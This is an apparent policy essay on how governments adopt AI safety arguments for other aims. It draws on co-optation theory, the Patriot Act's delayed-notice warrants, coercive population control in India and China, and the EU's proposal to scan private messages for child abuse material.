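# When Governments Adopt AI Safety Arguments for Other Purposes

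## What it means for a safety policy to serve other aims

In the late 1970s, volunteers across the United States began to set up community mediation programmes, where people could settle disputes without a judge. They thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive, and they wanted communities to control how conflicts were resolved. Over the next 25 years, the court system adopted mediation. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces how this made the movement steadily more institutional and led to varying degrees of co-optation by the system it had meant to bypass. A judge can support mediation for a reason its founders never had, such as having fewer cases to hear, and that reason gives the judge little interest in preserving community control.

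Co-optation happens when a more powerful actor adopts a group's arguments or demands and uses them for aims the group did not have. Anyone who campaigns against a danger runs this risk, because campaigners rarely carry out the policies they ask for. That is the job of an implementer, the government body that writes, applies or enforces a policy. Its officials may share the campaigners' fear, but they may also want the policy because it holds back a foreign competitor, helps a domestic industry or lets them watch a population.

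In AI policy, the campaigners belong to what is loosely called the AI safety community, the researchers, funders, campaigners and company staff who work mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of them, describes a diverse set of advocates who want government to mitigate AI's harms and keep its development in line with human values. Their best-known text, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They mainly want companies to test frontier models (the most capable of their time) for dangerous abilities before release, tell governments about very large training runs, and guard the trained parameters, or weights, against theft. They also want government institutes whose staff can examine models themselves, and international agreements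 on the worst risks. Many support limits on who may buy advanced AI chips, and some want development to stop altogether. Nearly all of these measures would give a government new information about a valuable industry or new power over it. Governments can use both for many purposes besides safety, so US controls on exporting AI chips to China, or the June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, raise the question of whose aims they serve.

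### Four things that resemble co-optation

Two parties can want the same policy for different reasons without either one using the other. A minister who fears a terrorist with an engineered virus and a researcher who fears for humanity at large will both want AI companies to keep their models from helping with such work. If the minister writes a rule requiring this, the two are allies whose interests honestly overlap. The arrangement becomes co-optation when the implementer keeps using the safety argument but no longer pursues the aim behind it. An observer may be unable to distinguish co-optation from an honest overlap for years, as long as nothing forces a choice between the aims.

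Safety-washing is easier to distinguish from co-optation because it changes nothing. It is a gesture, such as a pledge with no test that its signatory could fail, or a summit declaration that commits nobody to anything. Co-optation has substantial effects, such as companies losing markets, agencies gaining powers, or users losing access to a product, and the complaint is about the purpose of those changes.

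Regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain, differs from co-optation by government in who benefits. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in the journal *AI & Society*, defines capture more broadly, as the use of regulation by organisations with economic or political power "to unjustly enrich themselves". It argues that AI safety has enormous potential for such capture, examines the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. The article is concerned with rules that enrich the wrong people, but specialists in AI policy seem to worry more that rules will never arrive. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, whose main fears were an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses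 some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, found 249 instances that fit its patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025. All of this literature looks for a company behind the policy. In co-optation by government, the government implementing the policy has the other aim and the regulated companies may be among the losers, though a single policy can suffer from both problems.

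Function creep is the spread of a power or tool from the purpose that justified it to other purposes. Nobody has to plan it, and every new use may be lawful. A well-documented example is the American delayed-notice search warrant, which lets agents search a home or business and tell the owner only weeks or months later. Congress authorized these warrants in Section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law it passed in October 2001 after the attacks of 11 September. Agents used them sparingly at first. Truthout's *Peekaboo, I See You* gives a figure of 47 searches between September 2001 and April 2003.

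Congress later required the federal courts to publish a yearly count of requests for delayed-notice search warrants, with the offence behind each request. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 12,870 requests for new warrants or extensions in the year to September 2014, in *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. Terrorism was the offence in 38 of them (0.3%) and drugs in 83%. Two years later the office counted 15,241 requests, of which judges turned down 35. Terrorism was the offence in 71 (about 0.5%) and drugs in 82%. By the year to September 2023 the total had passed 26,000, according to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, and drug cases still made up 72% of the warrant requests.

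These numbers look worse for the public argument for the power than for the statute itself. The ACLU notes that such warrants existed before the Patriot Act, which codified and enhanced them. Techdirt, in *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*, quotes a critic who pointed out that Section 213 covers every federal offence, and that the Justice Department had told a senator as early as October 2003 that it was using the power in cases with no link to terrorism. Truthout quotes an official defence of the power that included the phrase "the war on terror and our efforts to combat serious criminal conduct". Terrorism investigations are also far rarer than drug investigations, and terrorism investigators can search secretly under a separate foreign-intelligence law, whose searches are not included in this count. So the power's legal scope hardly expanded, but Congress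 passed Section 213 in response to an emergency and agents then used it for ordinary police work.

### Three theories and what they predict

Social scientists got the term "co-optation" largely from Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. Selznick found that the agency protected itself by bringing the region's agricultural colleges and farm organisations into its decisions. They stopped threatening it, but in return they shifted its farm programme towards the better-off farmers they served. On this account, a government that takes safety researchers into its offices should end up with somewhat different policies, as well as better political cover for the policies it already had.

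William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) gave the word a narrower sense. According to Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998), Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and measured success in two ways: whether opponents came to accept the group as a legitimate voice for its interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Together, the two measures give four possible outcomes.

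| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Group accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Group not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

For Gamson, then, a co-opted group gains access to decision-making but not the policies it wants. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, complains that Gamson's own analysis scarcely uses this typology, but it is helpful here because it includes a case that the everyday sense of "co-optation" obscures. A government can enact what a group asked for while shutting the group out, which the typology classifies as "preemption". Advocates of AI safety can lose control of an argument by gaining access without policy or policy without access, and the wider definition of co-optation covers both whenever the government's aims are not theirs.

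Gamson credited success mostly to factors a group controls, such as making a single clear demand and having a centralised organisation. Several reanalyses of his data agreed, at least in part. But Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and attributed success to broad national crises instead. If Goldstone was right, officials take up an argument when a crisis makes it useful to them, and the people who made it have less control than they suppose over when it is taken up, and perhaps over how it is used.

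In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why businesses sometimes support regulation. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected industry to fight costly rules, but he met industry representatives who feared that economists might succeed in abolishing some of them. He named his explanation after the supporters of Sunday closing laws in the American South. Baptists lobby for a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers favour the same ban because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Both gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances did best where a widespread public concern had a "solution" that moved money from one group to another.

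The theory makes testable predictions. According to the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience*, a rule should emerge and last only if both parties back it. Its details should suit the bootlegger, who cares about them, while the Baptist cares about the principle. It should also be hard to repeal, because those who profit will defend a bargain that cost them a good deal to strike. The R Street Institute has already cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists of AI regulation. But Yandle's bootleggers are private parties who profit from a rule, so the theory must be extended to cover cases where the second interest belongs to the state. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

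Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with standing names a thing that must survive (a nation, say), declares that something threatens its existence, and asks an audience to accept extraordinary steps such as secrecy or bypassing ordinary procedure. The move succeeds if the audience accepts it, whether the danger is real or imaginary. Wæver warned early on that states could exploit this to expand their own power without good reason. The theory therefore predicts that an alarm, once officials accept it, will permit more than the person who raised it intended.

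In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for this process in the United States. They collected 25 "speech acts" (official documents, statements by scientific and technical groups, and news articles), tagged passages with thirty codes such as "adversary" and "regulation", and examined how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. Government texts fell into two main styles. Some described a threat, with an identifiable enemy, urgency, and a military response. Others described a risk, a diffuse danger to manage through regulation and monitoring. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was one of the risk texts, with 20.3% of its coded passages under "regulation" and 1.6% under "militarization". In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress,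 the figures were 3.3% and 10.7%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in that report.

Scientific and technical groups mostly wrote about a threat to humanity as a whole. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, took this view and called for cooperation between states. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction as a text that explicitly presents a threat to humanity, so advocates themselves supplied some of the language of emergency. A few writers outside government, notably the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), instead described a threat to the United States and the "free world", with China as the rival.

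These counts depend on the choice of 25 texts, and an order that instructs agencies to regulate will naturally mention regulation more often than a defence commission's report will. The study also compares documents with one another rather than tracing an argument from an advocate's statement to an official's memo. Still, it offers a plausible account of how officials take up an advocate's argument. No government acts for humanity as a whole, so a national body has to take up a warning about humanity before anything happens, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that each body tends to describe AI in the terms of its own mandate. A defence institution that takes up the warning is likely to turn it into one about a rival. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general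 intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The commission accepted that the technology was momentous and concluded that the country should build it faster, which is close to the opposite of what most people who warn of extinction want.

### Five kinds of evidence about purpose

Five kinds of evidence can help reveal a policy's purpose, even though nobody can directly observe the motives of the thousands of officials in a government.

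Officials' statements are the obvious place to begin, but they are the easiest evidence to over-read. Securitisation theory treats public statements as tools for winning consent, so a claim that a measure is "for safety" proves little on its own. An admission that conflicts with the official story deserves more weight. So does a remark to a different audience, such as the Justice Department's 2003 letter about Section 213, which is better evidence than speeches about terrorism.

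Another test is whether a policy's means fit the stated risk. A rule against AI help with biological weapons should cover all the models that can give such help and no others. If it instead depends on where a company has its headquarters, the stated risk does not explain it. But a poor fit can also have innocent causes. Yandle's early files were full of expensive regulatory blunders. For example, cars had to carry catalytic converters to cut emissions, but drivers then ruined them with cheap leaded petrol. Yandle came to think that regulators in such cases were making their own jobs easier, since simple, uniform rules take less work to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

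Unequal treatment of like cases is harder to excuse. If two companies sell models with the same dangerous ability and an agency restricts only one, danger cannot be the whole reason. But outsiders may struggle to judge whether two cases are alike, because officials may know something about one of the models that they may be unable to disclose.

The best evidence of an implementer's priorities is, in principle, what it gave up when its aims conflicted. As long as one policy serves both safety and trade, an official can sincerely claim to care about both. When a foreign government offers a trade concession in return for dropping a safety rule, the official has to choose, and the choice shows which aim matters more to them in a way that a speech would not. Such conflicts do not always arise, and when they do, the bargaining is often private.

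The last kind of evidence is what happened to the measure after the stated risk was dealt with. A measure aimed only at that risk should shrink or end, so if it stays in place or grows, it may serve another purpose. But laws also tend to persist through inertia, and Yandle's theory predicts that beneficiaries will defend a rule whatever its original purpose, so survival alone is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when an agency refuses to lift a restriction after the company has fixed the fault and will not say what further repair would satisfy it.

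None of these settles a case alone, and they can conflict. An implementer may talk only about competition and still write a rule that closely fits the safety risk.

### Why motive is not a verdict

Most policies have several aims because they need several supporters. Legislators vote for the same clause for different reasons, and the department that drafts a rule may want something that the department enforcing it does not. Since a law often has no single purpose, it is more useful to ask which aim shaped its details and which would take priority if the aims conflicted.

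A self-interested motive also does not make a policy harmful. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US government that orders AI companies to secure their model weights so that China, its rival, cannot copy them. The same security keeps the weights from criminals and terrorists, which makes everyone safer. The two writers also cite biological weapons as a precedent. The United States ended its programme to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries, and the risk of biological attack fell worldwide. Other states made similar calculations about their own security, and the international ban came afterwards. Campaigners who rejected those decisions because the motives were self-interested would have given up a large safety benefit. As the catalytic converters show, a well-intentioned rule can also make the air dirtier.

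Motive matters because it helps predict what the implementer will do next. Officials who restrict a technology because they fear an accident have a reason to apply the restriction to their own side, and to keep it when a rival offers something in return for lifting it. Officials who want to stay ahead of the rival have no such reason to do either. Rivalry may even make them less careful at home. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that national securitisation can feed an arms race in which states act less cautiously and find it harder to reach agreements. Both groups of officials might sign the same regulation, but an advocate who welcomed it would be relying on fear of an accident in one case and on the desire to stay ahead in the other.

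## Population control in India and China

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Smithsonian Magazine counts it among the most influential books of the twentieth century. By 1971 it had been reprinted 20 times, according to The Conversation, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Starvation on that scale did not occur, but by 1980 Indian government doctors had sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, and China had begun to restrict most couples to one child.

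Some campaigners for population control had explicitly called for coercion, so it would be too simple to say that the Indian and Chinese governments corrupted a humane cause. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* records that Ehrlich recommended compulsory sterilisation for India and called it "coercion in a good cause". In *The Population Bomb*, he also said he was astonished that Americans would use military force abroad but were horrified at making population control a condition of food aid.

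### What the advocates wanted

Margaret Sanger and her allies in the early birth control movement campaigned to make contraceptives legal and available to women who wanted them. Contraceptives also served the aim of population controllers, who wanted fewer births, and many American family planning officials came to put that aim first, according to a review of Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* (2008) in The New York Review of Books. Demographers had long expected birth rates to fall by themselves as countries grew healthier and richer, but around 1950 they began to describe population growth as a threat that governments had to tackle before development could succeed.

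President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred spent on development. With famine looming in India, he used food aid to press its government to meet family planning targets. The Population Council, which American foundations and the US government supported, was also in a hurry and sent India large shipments of unsterile intrauterine devices with too few inserters. A reviewer of Matthew Connelly's history of population control says that most family planning programmes were not coercive, that coercion was never stated US policy, and that Connelly dwells too much on the worst cases.

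*The Limits to Growth* (1972) based its warning about population growth on a computer model. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists, scientists and officials. The model linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, growth continued until resources ran short, and then industry and population collapsed during the twenty-first century. The team recommended halting the growth of both together.

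In 1952, before any of these warnings, India became the first developing country to adopt a family planning policy, according to Seminar's *Population policy*, after its Family Planning Association had lobbied the planners. The health minister wanted a programme without contraceptives, but Prime Minister Nehru overrode that objection in favour of a more flexible one.

### India's Emergency, 1975–77

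On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a national emergency. Her government arrested opposition leaders, censored the press and banned strikes. It also announced a twenty-point economic programme, which did not mention family planning. The World Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976), prepared for a visit by the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, describes the omission as surprising and notes that family planning later featured prominently in a separate five-point programme by Gandhi's younger son, Sanjay.

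India's health minister, Karan Singh, presented a National Population Policy in April 1976. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) describes how it worked. The central government set sterilisation targets, and some districts and individual civil servants received quotas of people to bring in. In Bihar, the state's most senior civil servant ordered that health staff who missed their target be censured, that those who achieved less than 75% of it lose their pay rises, and that those who achieved less than 50% be dismissed. Uttar Pradesh withheld the June 1976 wages of more than 24,000 health workers who had missed their quotas.

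Officials then passed the pressure on to citizens, some of whom had to show a sterilisation certificate to get irrigation water, subsidised food or treatment at a public clinic. In a book passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Connelly adds electricity, rickshaw licences and promotions to the list, and writes that even policemen and train conductors had quotas.

The best available count comes from the Shah Commission, an inquiry the next government set up in May 1977. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a parliamentary answer, reproduces its figures. In 1975–76 the states carried out 2.62 million sterilisations against a target of 2.49 million. The following year they carried out 8.13 million, nearly twice the new target. The excess varied greatly from place to place.

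| 1976–77 | Target | Sterilisations | Ratio to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |

Sur gives a slightly higher total of 8.3 million, from a 1979 study by the population researcher Davidson Gwatkin. The commission's count for one large state, Karnataka, stops a month early, which may explain part of the gap. About three-quarters of the operations were vasectomies. In September 1976 alone, doctors performed more than 1.7 million sterilisations, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

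The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation (Sur gives 1,778) and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people. These counts include only reported cases, and the camps offered no aftercare, so the true numbers could be higher.

Accounts differ on how important money was. The New York Review of Books describes large payments that drew in the hungry, but Sur cites a survey in four northern and central states that found nobody who had agreed for the money. About 72% had acted under the influence of government officials and 19% on their own initiative.

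Foreign lenders knew something of the coercion. A Swedish diplomat who toured a joint Swedish and World Bank population project during the Emergency admitted that stories of young, unmarried men being dragged off to be sterilized were true "in far too many cases". McNamara arrived in November 1976, two months after sterilizations peaked, and was scheduled to meet Karan Singh. His draft arrival statement praised India's "very healthy economic outlook", and the Bank was then urging other donors to keep up their aid. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because critics had already published objections. In *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, Warwick objected to the coercion on civil and moral grounds and complained of a "curious double standard" in the editorial comment on it.

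The lenders could hardly have forced the programme on India in 1976. The World Bank's briefing said India's problem was no longer how to get more aid but how to use what it had, and put the country's foreign reserves above $2.5 billion. A few years earlier GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed a $20 million American grant for India's family planning and concluded that the programme needed only limited foreign assistance. President Johnson had leverage in the 1960s because India was short of food, but a decade later the lenders mainly supplied approval, which they could have withheld.

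Mrs Gandhi unexpectedly called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. Her Congress party won 154 seats, down from 352 in 1971. Malkin, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, reported for *Time* that sterilisation had cost her the election "above everything else", and later scholars found that the Congress vote fell substantially where the sterilisation drives had been harshest. Gulhati (1977), in the World Bank staff paper *India's Population Policy*, wrote that the government had begun to retreat before the vote. The new government rejected compulsion outright in April.

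Gulhati judged that the Emergency had set family planning back badly. It may also have damaged trust in other public health care. Using a national survey from 2015–16, Sur found that households in states with more sterilisations in 1976–77 were less likely to use public clinics, even though these were nearly free and their staff were better qualified than most private practitioners. Sur estimated that an average rise in sterilisations above the previous level reduced the use of public health care by 18.6 percentage points, against a sample average of 44.2%. The size of the effect is somewhat doubtful, because it is very large for a single year four decades earlier and the estimate relies on comparisons between a few dozen states. The direction is plausible, since people in the worst-hit states also reported less confidence in government doctors.

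### China's one-child policy

China's birth rate was already falling fast when its leaders adopted the one-child rule. The best estimate from imperfect data is that the birth rate and the population growth rate both halved between 1971 and 1978. Law & Liberty credits the decline to propaganda rather than force, though historians disagree about how voluntary the campaign was. Either way, the leadership adopted its harshest measure after a milder one had already brought the birth rate down considerably.

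Anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008), based on more than two decades of research, traces China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist and specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. Song was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, whose backing helped him gain an influential post, according to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010). In 1978 Song attended a conference on automatic control in Helsinki. There, according to the science writer Matt Ridley's retelling of Greenhalgh's account, the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder told him about *The Limits to Growth* over a beer.

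Control engineers describe a system by equations, choose the path they want it to follow, and calculate the input that will keep it there. In a population model, the input is the number of children per woman, which plays the role that steering does for a missile. Small differences in that number produce large differences in projected births over a century. If women average three children, and about 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and births more than quadruple after four generations. At one child per woman, births fall by about 95% over the same period. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that couples will keep having the same number of children for a hundred years unless the state intervenes. In China, the number of children per couple had already been falling for a decade.

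Song lobbied China's leaders between 1978 and 1980. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song used the resources and prestige of defence science to rework the Club of Rome's models "boldly and arbitrarily", redefined China's population problem, and persuaded the leaders that one child for nearly everyone was the only solution. Much of the case's value is that outsiders rarely learn how scientists influence Chinese leaders, whether on births then or on AI rules now. The government was already encouraging couples to stop at one child in 1979, so the case does not show that Song invented the policy. He pressed for a faster and nearly universal version, and his projections broke a political deadlock over how strict to be.

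China's leaders had their own reasons to listen. In December 1979, Deng Xiaoping told Japan's prime minister that China hoped to reach an income of about $1,000 per person by the end of the century. A smaller population makes such a target easier to reach. If output stays the same and the population is 10% smaller, income per person is 11% higher. In September 1980, the Communist Party published an open letter that asked its members to have only one child and set a goal of keeping the population under 1.2 billion by 2000. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) describes the policy as an attempt to engineer "national wealth, power, and global standing".

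From 1983, coercion was official policy in China. The rules required an IUD for every woman with one child, sterilisation for parents with two or more, and abortion for unauthorised pregnancies. Yet the International Planned Parenthood Federation and the UN Population Fund continued to support China's Family Planning Association, a nominally independent body whose leaders included government officials. The policy also lasted longer than the fear of overpopulation that had motivated it. In 2010 Marketplace reported that, according to officials, the policy had worked and would continue for several more years. By then, many couples no longer wanted a second child. The government ended the policy in 2015.

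### How much the implementers changed

Whether any of this was co-optation depends on whose cause is meant. *The Limits to Growth* called for an end to both industrial growth and population growth. Deng's government took up only the advice on population, and did so to speed up industry, which is a very clear case of co-optation.

It is harder to show that India's government used population control arguments for other purposes. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), a study of the Shah Commission's archive, argues that officials saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty, because economists and planners had long treated population control as a precondition for development. If so, Mrs Gandhi's ministers believed roughly what Western experts had been telling India since the 1950s. Their aims genuinely overlapped with those of population control advocates, and Ehrlich at least had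 no grounds to object to the means. People who had promoted contraception as a woman's own choice had a much better claim that the state had co-opted their work.

Delhi carried out nearly five times its quota of sterilisations, while Kerala fell short. A shared belief in population control does not explain the difference, since every state had heard the same warning about population growth. Gwatkin found that distance from the capital could account for two-thirds of the variation between states, which historians attribute to Sanjay Gandhi's personal influence across the north. Sur checked whether the states' population growth, economic development, earlier sterilisation record or past support for Congress followed the same pattern, and found that none did. The danger of famine does not explain the timing either. In 1976 India had about 17 million tons of grain in store, more than its permanent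 warehouses could hold, though a bad monsoon could have changed that.

Most of the 5.5 million additional sterilisations in 1976–77 probably resulted from Sanjay Gandhi's ambition, officials' fear for their jobs, and emergency powers that left nobody free to object. The argument for population control is also partly to blame. Under it, success meant a number of operations, which made it easy to set quotas and punish staff who missed them, and almost any harm seemed small compared with mass starvation. Some of the coercion predated the Emergency, as the historian Gyan Prakash points out in an extract published by the Indian History Collective.

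The argument caused more of the harm in China than in India. The Chinese state had the means of enforcement and wanted faster growth, and it would probably have restricted births in some form without Song. But the move to one child for almost everyone owed a great deal to projections that few leaders were equipped to challenge. *The Limits to Growth* had readers all over the world, yet family planning programmes outside Asia were far less coercive. The warning was dangerous mainly where governments could enforce a limit on births and did not have to answer for it. Chinese citizens had no chance to end the policy by voting, as Indians had done at their first opportunity.

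### Cairo and after

The movement formally changed course in September 1994, at the UN's International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo. A coalition of women's rights activists, public health experts and family planners committed itself to replacing programmes that had numerical targets with ones that supported women's right to make their own decisions and their health more generally. The evidence had made this easier to accept. Over the previous two decades, birth rates in developing countries had fallen about as quickly where programmes were limited as where they were aggressive, according to The New York Review of Books, and later research had largely refuted the early studies that linked lower fertility to economic growth.

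The Cairo conference therefore removed, on paper, the mechanism that had done the most harm in India, but this did little to improve the movement's standing with its opponents. Two months later the Republicans won control of the US Congress. The same review says their first act was to cut the American aid agency's family planning budget by 35%. Religious conservatives already wanted to restrict abortion and might well have made the cut without any scandal, but the old abuses gave them a powerful case. Millions of women who wanted contraceptives went without. When Ehrlich died at 93, a writer for the Institute for Family Studies suggested that he might have done more evil than anyone else among the twentieth century's elites, excluding political leaders and criminals.

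New principles did not reach every clinic. After 1977 India's programme turned from men to women, who now undergo 93% of the country's sterilisations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. In 2011 India accounted for 37% of all female sterilisations in the world, according to UN data cited by the Association for Asian Studies. Mass sterilisation camps also continued. In November 2014 women died after operations at a camp in Bilaspur, in central India. *Camp of Wrongs* (Sarojini, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2014) investigated the deaths for a group of Indian health organisations. The Family Planning Association of India, which had lobbied for a national policy around 1950, was part of a second investigating team. That team titled its report "Robbed of Choice and Dignity" and demanded an independent inquiry, the Deccan Herald reported.

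## Scanning private messages in the EU to find child abuse material

Almost everyone wants the police to stop the trade in images of child sexual abuse, whereas population control divided people from the start. In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed a regulation that could oblige messaging services to search their users' private messages for such images. Critics call the proposal "chat control". Within weeks Europol, the EU's police agency, had asked for more than the proposal offered. The EU's governments and the European Parliament were still arguing about the proposal in December 2026.

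The spread of child abuse material online was a real problem. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the American clearing house for reports of such material received more than 21 million reports in 2020, over a million of them about EU countries, and about 29 million in 2021. Most came from a handful of companies that scanned voluntarily, while many other companies did nothing. In Europe, voluntary scanning relied on a temporary exemption from privacy law that was due to expire in August 2024.

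### What a detection order would have required

Under the proposal, messaging and hosting companies would first assess how likely abusers were to use their services, and take steps to reduce the risk. If a national authority still saw a significant risk, it could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The court or body would need evidence that people had used the service, or a comparable one, for abuse "to an appreciable extent" in the previous 12 months. It would also have to find that the reasons for the order outweighed the harm to users' rights.

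An order could cover known images, new images, or grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Orders on images could last up to 24 months and orders on grooming up to 12. A court could usually order a search for new images only after a search for known ones had produced a significant number of reports. Grooming orders applied only to conversations that included a child.

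These were serious hurdles, but the court would be judging the service, not its users. Once it issued an order, the company would have to scan everyone on that service, or on the part named in the order, including people nobody suspected. A new EU Centre would supply the databases for the search, remove obvious false alarms, and forward the remaining reports to Europol and national police. The Commission wanted the Centre in the same place as Europol, with a Europol representative on its management board.

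The Commission considered narrower versions, including one that covered only known images, but chose the broadest of five options. It reasoned that known images may have circulated for years, so finding them seldom rescues a child from ongoing abuse, while finding new images and grooming is more likely to do so. Child safety can therefore explain the wide scope, and the scope alone does not suggest that anyone had another purpose.

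### How the scanning works

To find a known image, a program reduces each picture to a short digital signature, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that investigators have confirmed as abuse. Microsoft launched the best-known tool for this, PhotoDNA, in 2009, according to WeProtect's *Defending the privacy of child sexual abuse victims online*. Its hashes are "robust", so a picture still matches after someone resizes or recompresses it. A new image has no hash in the database, so an AI model trained on examples estimates how likely it is to show abuse. Other models estimate how likely a text is to be grooming. Both kinds of model are much more likely than hash matching to mistake a family's beach photograph or a joke between teenagers for abuse.

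Neither method works on the company's servers if messages are end-to-end encrypted. The sender's phone scrambles each message with a key that only the phones in the conversation hold, so the company cannot read what its servers carry. The scanner must therefore run on the phone itself, before the message is encrypted or after it is decrypted, which is called client-side scanning. This leaves the encryption mathematically intact, but users lose the assurance that nobody outside the conversation learns what they said. A group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded in 2021 that client-side scanning is in effect bulk interception, spread across every device.

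Such a scanner also looks for whatever its operators set it to find. In 2023 a group of European newsrooms published an investigation of the proposal, *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance*. It cited research by Ana-Maria Cretu and Shubham Jain of Imperial College, who showed that someone could adapt a client-side scanner to recognise faces on people's phones without their knowledge. Apple, which had worked on its own scanner, said that summer that it could not scan for abuse images while preserving the privacy and security of messages.

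### A small error rate on a billion images

Even an accurate scanner makes many mistakes when almost everything it examines is innocent. As an invented example, suppose people send a billion images a day over a service, one in a million shows abuse, and the scanner catches 90% of those 1,000 abuse images. The number of innocent images it flags depends on its false alarm rate.

| Per day (hypothetical) | False alarm on 1 innocent image in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 innocent image in 1,000,000 |
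|---|---|---|
| Abuse images flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent images flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.09% | 47% |

Even if a scanner cleared 99.9% of innocent images, more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false. Hash matching can plausibly get much closer to the figures in the right-hand column than a classifier can, so the Commission's decision to include new images and grooming, which require a classifier, matters a great deal. Human reviewers could remove most of the errors, but only by looking at up to a million innocent private pictures a day.

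Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* provides a rough check on this from Germany. The federal agency that receives the American reports said that 99,375 of the 205,728 it received in 2024, or 48.3%, were not relevant under criminal law. Some of those will be pictures that are illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, so not all of them are errors. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, wrote that the Commission expected it to bring better reports and not more of them, with "many more safeguards than we have today", and complained of "fearmongering about false positives or surveillance" (Johansson, 2022).

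### Who wanted the law, and what else they wanted

The newsrooms' investigation found a well-funded campaign behind the proposal. At its centre was Thorn, an American non-profit that fights child abuse and also sells software to detect it, which made it both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms. The US Department of Homeland Security had spent $4.3 million on Thorn's licences since 2018. Thorn paid one lobbying firm more than €600,000 in 2022. A few days before the proposal was published, Johansson thanked Thorn's director in a letter for evidence that had "served as the basis to draft this proposal".

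Another supporter, WeProtect, was an alliance against online abuse founded by EU, British and American authorities. A senior Commission official who helped draft the proposal sat on its board. From 2019, the Oak Foundation, an American charity, gave at least €24 million to members of the coalition that campaigned for the law. That coalition also included long-established children's charities with no products to sell, such as Terre des hommes.

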